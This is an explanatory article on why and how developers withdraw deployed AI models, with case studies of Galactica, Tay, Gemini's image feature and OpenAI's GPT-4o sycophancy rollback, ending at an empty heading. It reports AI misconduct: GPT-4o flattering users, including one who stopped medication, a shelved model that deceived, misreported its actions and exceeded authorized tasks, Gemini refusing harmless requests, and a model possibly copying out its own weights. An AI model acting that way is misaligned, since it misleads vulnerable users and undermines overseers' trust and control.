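# Withdrawing deployed AI models for safety reasons

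## What it means to withdraw a deployed AI model

Withdrawing a deployed AI model means ending or reducing access to a model that people could already use. Developers sometimes do this because they have found the model unsafe, but much more often because it is old and costs money to run. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason applied.

Safety withdrawals go back at least to 2016, when Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay over toxic output, sixteen hours after launch. In 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, point to both cases and worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw models once other businesses have built products on them. The largest recent case involved such a model. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude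 Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access for every user.

A model can pass its tests and still need to be withdrawn later. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explain that testers cannot foresee every use, and that some dangers appear only when the model interacts with other systems or determined attackers. The model can also become more capable after release, as people connect it to tools or find better ways to prompt it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company merely raises its hourly limit on customer prompts. Autonomous agents that used to stall after a few minutes can then keep running, and somebody uses them for a campaign to destabilize a small country's government.

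### Hosted models and open-weight models

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training that are used to turn an input into an output. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users never receive a copy. When a user types a question into an app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the app sends the text to the servers, which calculate an answer and send it back. Other companies' software reaches the servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

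Each API request includes a model name. Some names include a date and refer to one fixed version, called a "snapshot". Others are pointers that the developer can move to a different version. In OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of models being retired, `gpt-4-turbo` points to the April 9, 2024 snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, `chat-latest` points to the latest Instant model currently used in ChatGPT. When OpenAI moves that pointer, every product that uses the name switches to a different model without any action from the people who built it, and they may not notice the change.

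To withdraw a model, the host sets its servers to stop accepting the model's name, so requests fail. This takes minutes or hours, however long the decision took. Anthropic received the order about Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Withdrawing a model from only some users is harder, because a host can separate them only by what it already knows about them. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

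Cloud resellers complicate withdrawal because many customers reach a model through them and have no direct dealings with the developer. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply to the platforms Anthropic operates, including some that run inside other companies' clouds. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude have their own schedules, so a model may still be sold there after Anthropic has retired it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to include the right to restrict access in their contracts, and to take particular care when a partner holds the weights.

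Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, ranging from models that nobody outside the company can access to releases that include the training data and code as well as the model. The levels in between, from least to most open, include app-only models such as Midjourney v7, API models such as Claude 4, and downloadable models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1.

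Whether a developer can fully withdraw a model depends mainly on whether its weights have been made downloadable. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit request rates, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. The holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety measures and share the result without the developer's knowledge. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can still take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a motivated person can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

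This permanence is also part of the appeal of downloadable weights. A research group that has built on them does not have to switch models when the developer loses interest, and it depends less on a handful of providers.

Hosting a model gives its developer the means to withdraw it but doesn't guarantee an effective withdrawal. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) states that developers of closed models can "in theory" reduce, restrict or block access. In practice, the developer has to notice the misuse, be willing to lose the business and be the only holder of the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

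### The forms a withdrawal can take

From mildest to strongest, roughly:

| Form | What the developer does | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature | Keeps the model running but turns off one ability, such as web browsing | Turning the ability back on |
| Restricting who has access | Cuts off some users and keeps others | Readmitting them |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version in place of the current one | Bringing the newer version back |
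| Suspension | Cuts off access for the time being | Meeting the condition for its return |
| Retirement | Ends access permanently, usually on a date announced in advance | A fresh decision to serve the stored weights |
| Deletion of the weights | Destroys the model itself, including its backups | Training it again |

O'Brien and colleagues use a finer scale, from blocking single users to destroying the model and its associated systems, but these six are enough to describe the cases.

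Companies routinely use the milder forms of withdrawal for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2024, OpenAI closed `gpt-4-32k` to new users but let existing users continue for another year. In a safety emergency, a developer could use the same mechanism to keep emergency services connected, for example, while cutting off everyone else.

A temporary withdrawal can disrupt users more than a permanent one. Fable 5 was only suspended, and Anthropic restored access globally on July 1, nineteen days after the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But the suspension came without warning, and Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A retirement with months of notice is permanent, but it gives customers time to test a replacement.

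Retirement is also not always permanent. OpenAI tells customers that they may sometimes be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could offer them again. Its other reasons included research on past models and a more speculative concern for the models' welfare.

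That promise is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom considers a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities, such as building biological weapons. Switching it off would leave the weights on a disk, where an outsider could steal them or the AI itself might manage to copy them out. If the danger is severe enough, he argues, Anthropic should break its commitment. His argument is strongest for a model far more dangerous than its rivals. Deleting an ordinary old chatbot would add very little safety and would prevent researchers from studying it.

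### Telling a safety withdrawal from an ordinary retirement

Most retirements are routine. Deprecating a model means announcing its end, and retirement comes when access stops. Anthropic has historically deprecated most of its models around a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. The company says it does this because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the same reason for retiring that model on January 5, 2026. OpenAI cited declining usage for a batch it deprecated in September 2025. For another batch, due to be retired on October 23, 2026, it cited reliability and making it easier for developers to choose the right model.

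These explanations may be entirely true, but companies can have reasons to misdescribe a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues write that a company that pulls a model faces reputational, financial and legal risks, and may lose ground to a less careful competitor. It therefore has a motive to describe a safety withdrawal as routine. A company may also be tempted to cite safety when it is cutting costs, because safety is a more respectable public reason. Often several reasons hold at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduce their lists of retired models by mentioning the launch of "safer and more capable" ones, which doesn't show how much safety counted for any particular model.

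The length of notice is a better clue than the wording of an announcement to whether a model was withdrawn for safety reasons. Anthropic promises at least sixty days' notice for its publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster when safety or compliance requires it. So if an OpenAI model gets the full six months, either the company saw no urgent danger or it accepted the danger for that long.

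Deciding never to release a model is different from withdrawing one, even when the motive is the same. For example, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to Reuters, before any customers depended on it. A developer that withdraws a model has to deal with people who have already built it into their work, and sometimes with harm that has already happened. It can also learn from the model's real use, which a shelved model never has.

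### Safeguards, jailbreaks and marginal risk

Arguments over whether to withdraw a model often center on its safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and can monitor accounts and ban those that show suspicious patterns. It can also add a classifier, a smaller system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Developers increasingly combine these measures so that one may stop a request that another misses. A cautious classifier also blocks harmless work, and Anthropic said many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

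The developer of a hosted model can tighten a classifier for all users at once, which often makes withdrawal unnecessary. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the classifier, and can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. It suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and it expects that someone will eventually find universal ones. If that is right, a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal would take every hosted model off the market. Anthropic made this argument while its own product was under order, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't affect whether the technical premise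 is true. A rule that required a universal jailbreak would also have a gap, because a narrow one could be dangerous if it released the wrong information.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with the other tools available. One can write it as a difference:

marginal risk of a model = risk with the model available − risk with everything else available but not the model

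In June 2026, Anthropic said that the jailbreak it had been shown uncovered only minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Marginal risk can understate the benefit of withdrawing several models together. If two companies sell equally dangerous models, each model adds almost no risk as long as the other is available. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, and withdrawing either model alone would achieve little, but withdrawing both might reduce risk a great deal. Bengio and colleagues raise a related problem with successive releases, where each may add an acceptably small amount of risk but the total can still become large.

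### Five questions for each case

Withdrawals can be compared by what triggered them, who decided on them and what exactly the developer switched off. The public reason is a starting point for identifying the trigger, and the timing, the notice period and any leaked or published findings can support it or count against it. The decision may have been made by the developer, a cloud partner or a government, and a company that obeys an order may disagree with it, as Anthropic did. A headline about a model's removal may refer to the app, the API, one version or one feature.

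After a developer withdraws a model, people may still have access to earlier versions, the same model through resellers, copies on private machines and rival models with the same abilities. The hardest question to answer is what the withdrawal achieved, because the developer can count the requests that stopped but usually cannot see how many users took the same requests to another company's model.

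## Meta takes down the Galactica demo (2022)

Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, on November 15, 2022. A small team at Papers with Code, a Meta-owned site that pairs research papers with their software, built it to help researchers cope with a literature too large for anyone to read. Search engines find documents but leave people to read and combine them. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) proposed a model that would learn the literature during training and then write the review article or encyclopedia entry itself.

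Meta trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. About 48 million papers supplied 83% of the tokens, and the rest came mostly from computer code, reference works and databases of things like molecules and proteins. The model came in five sizes, from 125 million parameters (another name for weights) to 120 billion. The team limited the size of the largest so that it would run on a single server and other researchers could use it.

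Galactica's test results were good for 2022. The largest version got 68.2% right when asked for 434 well-known equations by name, compared with 49.0% for the latest version of GPT-3. It scored 20.4% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size, scored 8.8%. A version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text scored 33.6%.

Meta also put up a public demo at galactica.org, where visitors typed in a title or a question and the model wrote a text. The site advertised that Galactica could summarize papers, solve math problems and generate wiki articles. In a post quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, promised that a user could type some text and get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

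### What users found

Scientists first asked the demo about subjects they knew. In *Galactica*, a chat thread among users of the proof-checking program Lean, Xu (2022) called one result hilarious. Another mathematician in the thread, Johan Commelin, requested an article on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project he had led to verify a difficult modern proof by computer. The demo produced an article about a video game of that name, starring a telekinetic alien called Rex. According to the article, the game came out in 2007 and players controlled it with Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft did not sell until 2010.

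That error is easy to spot, but Commelin's other query produced a subtler one. He asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean's notation. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The demo instead returned the statement that if an odd prime *p* divides *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* − *cᵖ*, then *p* divides *a*, *b* or *c*. This is a different claim, and it's false, though a reader who didn't know some number theory would have had no reason to doubt it. For example, if *p* = 3, *a* = *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the expression is 8 + 8 − 1 = 15, which is divisible by 3, but 3 divides neither 2 nor 1.

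Other scientists also found errors in the demo's output. Two researchers tested it on their own fields for The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* and found that it used the right vocabulary but mixed up the details of related algorithms. The psychologist Gary Marcus put the error rate of a generated article about him at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found citations that credited real researchers with papers that did not exist.

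Galactica invented references because it generated the titles of cited papers piece by piece, like any other text, without looking them up in a list of real papers. In the training text, the team had wrapped each citation in special markers and written it as a title and an author's surname. Taylor and colleagues also tried identifying papers by codes. They found that titles led to more invented papers in the smaller models but were more accurate overall, so they chose titles.

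In Meta's own tests, the largest version of Galactica had been given the passage leading up to a citation in a real paper and had named the cited paper 36.6% of the time. The best search tool in the comparison did so 8.2% of the time, so this was a real advance for a tool that suggests papers to a person who then checks them. But it is a poor rate for a tool that writes whole articles, even allowing that some of the misses were real and relevant papers.

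Users also got offensive text out of the demo, although Galactica had compared well with other models in the team's tests. One test counted how often a model rated the more stereotyped of two sentences as likelier. An unbiased model would score 50, and Galactica scored 60.5 against GPT-3's 67.2. Galactica also continued ordinary prompts with less toxic text than its rivals. These results don't contradict what users found, because neither test measured what happened when someone asked outright for something offensive. AI Engineer (2026), summarizing a talk by Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, describes a model that went along with unsuitable requests.

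Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that Willie Agnew, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, got no results for three legitimate queries: "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS". Vice thought automated filters were the likely cause. If so, the filters blocked a major field of medicine while letting fabricated papers through.

### The dispute

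Meta took the demo down early on Thursday, November 17, about two days after launch. Most accounts give the figure as three days, which counts both the Tuesday and the Thursday. Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and announced that it had "paused the demo for now". It set no condition for bringing the demo back and never restored it. Nobody outside the company had ordered the removal.

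Critics objected mainly to how Meta had presented the tool. Every language model of the time made things up, but Meta had offered this one as a way to access scientific knowledge, and its errors were written in the style of a journal article. Black expected such text to slip into real submissions and other authors to copy its false citations into their own papers. Simon Greenhill, a professor at the University of Auckland, called it a great service to paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole idea because a language model has information only about which words tend to occur together.

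LeCun replied that Galactica was a demo and a convenience for writers, like a car's driving assistant, and was not meant to replace a scientist's own thinking. He argued that good papers, including those written with Galactica's help, would still contain new science. He also objected to judging the model by the quick trials people were posting on Twitter. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, answered that if the makers didn't want people to submit titles for wiki articles, the home page should not have invited them to. Davis's point is hard to answer, especially given LeCun's own promise of a complete paper.

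LeCun's broader prediction has held up better, as researchers have since used language models for drafting. The Decoder pointed out at the time that stopping Galactica would not prevent this, because scientists might turn to general-purpose models that were even less accurate.

A year later, Taylor gave an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted on his blog. Taylor said the team had eight people, about a tenth as many as other groups building such models, and that they were overstretched and "lost situational awareness at launch". They released a base model, which is trained only to continue text and lacks the further training that teaches a model to answer helpfully and refuse some requests. The demo had four disclaimers about made-up content, which the team assumed in good faith would be enough.

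Taylor also said the team wanted to see what scientists would ask, partly because their queries would be useful for that further training. He complained that journalists had instead queried the model outside its domain, but conceded that the team should have known better. His complaint applies to only some of the failures, since Black and Commelin had asked about science and mathematics.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023) that the company pulled the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said people had mistaken a low-key research release for a product, and she believed that Galactica made things up less than other models. She also said Meta had probably misjudged expectations and had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use alongside a model. In *Meta released and quickly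 withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, Andrew Ng, the founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, supported the research but would have preferred a more thorough assessment of benefits and harms before the demo went up.

### What stayed available

Meta withdrew only the website's demo. The announcement of the pause said the models were still available to researchers, and the code stayed on GitHub. On November 18, a staff member at Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, also switched off the widget that let visitors run the largest model from its download page, according to the page's edit history (Hugging Face, 2022).

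Anyone could still download the model files. In late July 2026, Meta's download page for the largest version, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, was still up and showed 701 downloads in the previous month. The model's licence forbids commercial use, and the accompanying notes caution against using it in production without safeguards. The package index PyPI also still listed Meta's software for running the models at that time. Microsoft's Azure AI catalogue has an entry for the smallest version, *facebook-galactica-125m*, last updated in May 2023. Meta could not recall the copies people already have even if all these pages were removed.

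So the withdrawal mostly affected casual visitors. It probably reduced the chance that a student would mistake a made-up article for a real one, which was Pineau's stated concern. It did much less to stop paper mills, which have the motive and ability to run a downloaded model and are not much hindered by a non-commercial licence. Stopping them would have required withholding the weights from the start.

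Meta was more careful with its next model, Llama, which it released in February 2023 only to researchers who filled in a form to get the weights. When asked why, LeCun blamed the reaction to Galactica, saying people had thrown "vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a model available to everyone. About a week after Llama's release, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

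### Tay and Gemini

Microsoft had a similar experience in 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot. Users quickly got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Two days after the launch, its head of research, Peter Lee, apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

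Lee said in his apology that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious use. Within a week, the company accidentally switched Tay back on during testing, then removed it again when it flooded its followers with repeated messages. Tay never returned, and that December Microsoft launched a different chatbot, Zo, which avoided politics and religion.

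In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating images of people after users asked for historical scenes and received images such as German soldiers of 1943 with a mix of ethnicities. Gemini still answered questions and drew other subjects. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless requests.

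Google took six months to bring the feature back. In that time it built better test sets and had testers try to provoke bad output. In late August 2024 it began restoring images of people with a new image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers. It still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors. Google was the only one of the three companies to fix and restore the feature it had withdrawn.

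### Embarrassment or harm?

Public embarrassment was the immediate trigger each time. All of the companies acted within hours or days of the bad outputs spreading on social media, and none published a measurement of harm first. Tay's posts embarrassed Microsoft, but they also harmed the people they insulted. Google's pictures offended many who saw them, though the harm is harder to determine.

Galactica is the strongest case for the view that embarrassment alone led a company to withdraw a model. Critics predicted that it would slowly contaminate the scientific record, a harm nobody could have measured in two days. Pineau did cite a risk to users, but only a year later. On the day, LeCun announced the closure with a jab at the critics: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

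ChatGPT is a rough comparison. It launched thirteen days after Meta closed the demo and also stated falsehoods confidently, but OpenAI kept it online, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Unlike Galactica, it had been trained further with human feedback. OpenAI also admitted the problem prominently in its announcement and presented ChatGPT as a general chatbot, without claiming that it could organize science. Invented facts alone were therefore not enough to get a model withdrawn in late 2022. How much Meta had promised probably mattered more, and Pineau said that the gap between expectations and the research had been too big.

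## OpenAI reverses a GPT-4o update (April 2025)

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and users complained that the new version praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI restored the previous version within a week, and people could keep using ChatGPT in the meantime. Meta had no earlier version of Galactica to restore, so it could only close the demo.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. Under this definition, a wrong answer that the model gives to everyone is not sycophantic. OpenAI used the word more broadly, to include flattery and replies that fed a user's anger or encouraged impulsive decisions.

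### From release to rollback

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. Three days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a timeline and a much fuller explanation.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The company expected the change to be subtle and said little about it in the release notes.

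Users complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were more worrying. Reddit users compared answers that cheered on people who said they had stopped taking their medication, including one that said "I am so proud of you", according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025).

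By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the new version was not good enough. Altman admitted publicly that the last couple of updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", while the new one had instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

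An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, at first blamed the old system prompt for the problem. OpenAI later said that the wording wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Editing a prompt is quick but has a limited effect on behavior that a model learned in training. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that this behavior is stored in the weights (The Decoder, 2025).

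OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday, April 28. It took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the earlier version back first, and everyone had it by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. A host can refuse requests for a model much faster, but OpenAI had to switch its servers to different weights while still running a service with 500 million weekly users.

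### How the update came to flatter users

To build a ChatGPT model, OpenAI starts with a base model and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated answers more likely.

The score combines several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI also chooses how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which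 had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the score is

total reward = primary signal + *w* × user ratings

where *w* is the weight given to the ratings. An honest answer about the cereal cafe gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.4 from users. A flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. When *w* is 0, the honest answer wins. When *w* is 0.5, the honest answer scores 1.0 and the flattering one 1.05, so training now favors flattery. The primary signal prefers the honest answer as strongly as before, but it no longer settles the result. The switch happens as soon as *w* passes 0.4.

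Training can then magnify a small preference of this kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* studies a related setup, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. The developer then trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a fixed starting model. A simpler method is to generate *N* answers and keep the one with the highest reward. As *N* grows, the choice depends more on which answers get extremely high rewards. If many of those answers agree with the user's mistake, a larger *N* produces more agreement, even when the typical agreeable answer earns no more reward than the typical honest one.

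OpenAI blamed the feedback buttons only in part. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory (what it retains about a user) and added fresher data. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Its first post had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff similarly concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. These explanations are consistent, but they all come from OpenAI or its employees, and outsiders could not test them without the training data.

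### Why the update passed OpenAI's checks

Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, and the handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores went forward. OpenAI chose one known internally as HH.

HH did well on the offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before it reaches users and covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime, so they were poorly suited to finding a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health.

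The company next ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the developer compares their behavior with everyone else's. People preferred HH's answers, and four employees told the Times that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B tests had a serious weakness because they partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings, then treated good ratings as evidence that the training had worked. Good ratings could show that users liked the answers, but not that the answers were good for them. The testers and the public may have reacted so differently because someone who gets a single compliment has little reason to object, while people comparing screenshots online can see that everyone is getting the same compliments.

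Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model at length in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the updated GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. According to the Times, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in validating users.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the employees' account implies that OpenAI had a much clearer warning than its post suggests.

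OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of its pre-launch checks. Several scores were good and only the testers' impressions weighed against the update, so the company released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI should probably have foreseen this failure. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to the Times. OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior went against the spec.

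### What OpenAI promised and what it did

The most important promise in OpenAI's May 2 post was to formally treat behavior problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. OpenAI said it would do so based on indirect measures or testers' judgments, even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have been enough to block it.

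OpenAI also promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try updates early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI had promised users a choice of default personalities, which ChatGPT offered by late 2025.

OpenAI later added the missing test. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on an offline sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length before answering 0.040.

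A model trained to lower a sycophancy score should do well on a similar test, so figures from real conversations are more useful. In OpenAI's own early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users, though these figures are preliminary. That October, OpenAI also published results from new test sets, including one on emotional reliance.

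The clearest evidence that OpenAI will block a release over a model's behavior is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model showed more deceptive behavior in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its authorized tasks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

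Deception was on the May 2025 list, and this time improvements elsewhere didn't outweigh it. But an AI agent that exceeds its authority is also a security hazard, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had accessed outside systems, so it might well have shelved the model even without the earlier promise. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a popular model that was too flattering but otherwise safe.

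Commercial pressure for such a model continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to the Times. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### When a rollback is enough

Rollback is usually the easiest way to withdraw a model. The developer still has the earlier version and has already run it for the public, so it doesn't need to build or test a replacement. It can also act before it knows the cause. OpenAI started its rollback on Monday, while its teams were still working out what had gone wrong. The developer has much less reason to delay because customers keep a service they depend on and the company keeps their business.

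But a rollback works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault, and OpenAI's probably did. The company restored a version from late March that it called GG internally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered GG too. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI publicly described GG as having "more balanced" behavior, which may have been true compared with HH but did not show how sycophantic GG was.

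OpenAI chose GG before its release process included a sycophancy test, so it could not use one to find the last version without the problem, though it had measured GG's performance in coding and mathematics. A developer that rolls back a model because of a fault its tests missed has to build a test for that fault and run it on the older versions too. Otherwise, it may restore a milder form of the same fault.

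The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Some of the conversations took place well outside the few days when HH was in use. The cases suggest that removing HH left a serious problem in place, though they don't show that sycophancy caused the crises or which version each person was using. Wrongful-death lawsuits followed, and OpenAI eventually removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

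A rollback also removes the good parts of an update, some of which the developer may need. In April 2025 the good parts were mostly improvements in usefulness. If the update had also trained GPT-4o to resist a dangerous new jailbreak, restoring the earlier weights would have made the jailbreak work again. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some protections outside the weights, such as a classifier or a system prompt, which can stay in place when the model changes. OpenAI did adjust the system prompt of the version it kept in service.

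## OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT (2025–2026)

After the April 2025 rollback, ChatGPT ran a version of GPT-4o that still tended to flatter users. OpenAI removed the model that August, then brought it back within days when users protested. In February 2026, it permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By then, families were suing the company over deaths they blamed on the model, while some users credited it with keeping them alive.

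### The first removal

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, the longest of any model excluding the original ChatGPT model, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During the launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

The removal surprised users, and thousands posted complaints within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers.

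It is unclear whether safety played a part in this first removal. ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable people was already in the news. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* mentions a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations, published around the same time. The analysis found dozens of cases in which the chatbot made delusional claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* connects the removal to such reports. But OpenAI withdrew other older models at the same time, so a wish to simplify the menu explains the removal at least as well. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o very quickly, which would be surprising if it thought the model was dangerous.

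OpenAI then limited when GPT-4o answered. In September it announced a router that could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons at length before replying. It could do this mid-chat, whichever model the user had chosen. Users could still select GPT-4o, but OpenAI had partly withdrawn it from the conversations its admirers valued most.

A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes a live question session in late October in which questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for now.

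### The second removal

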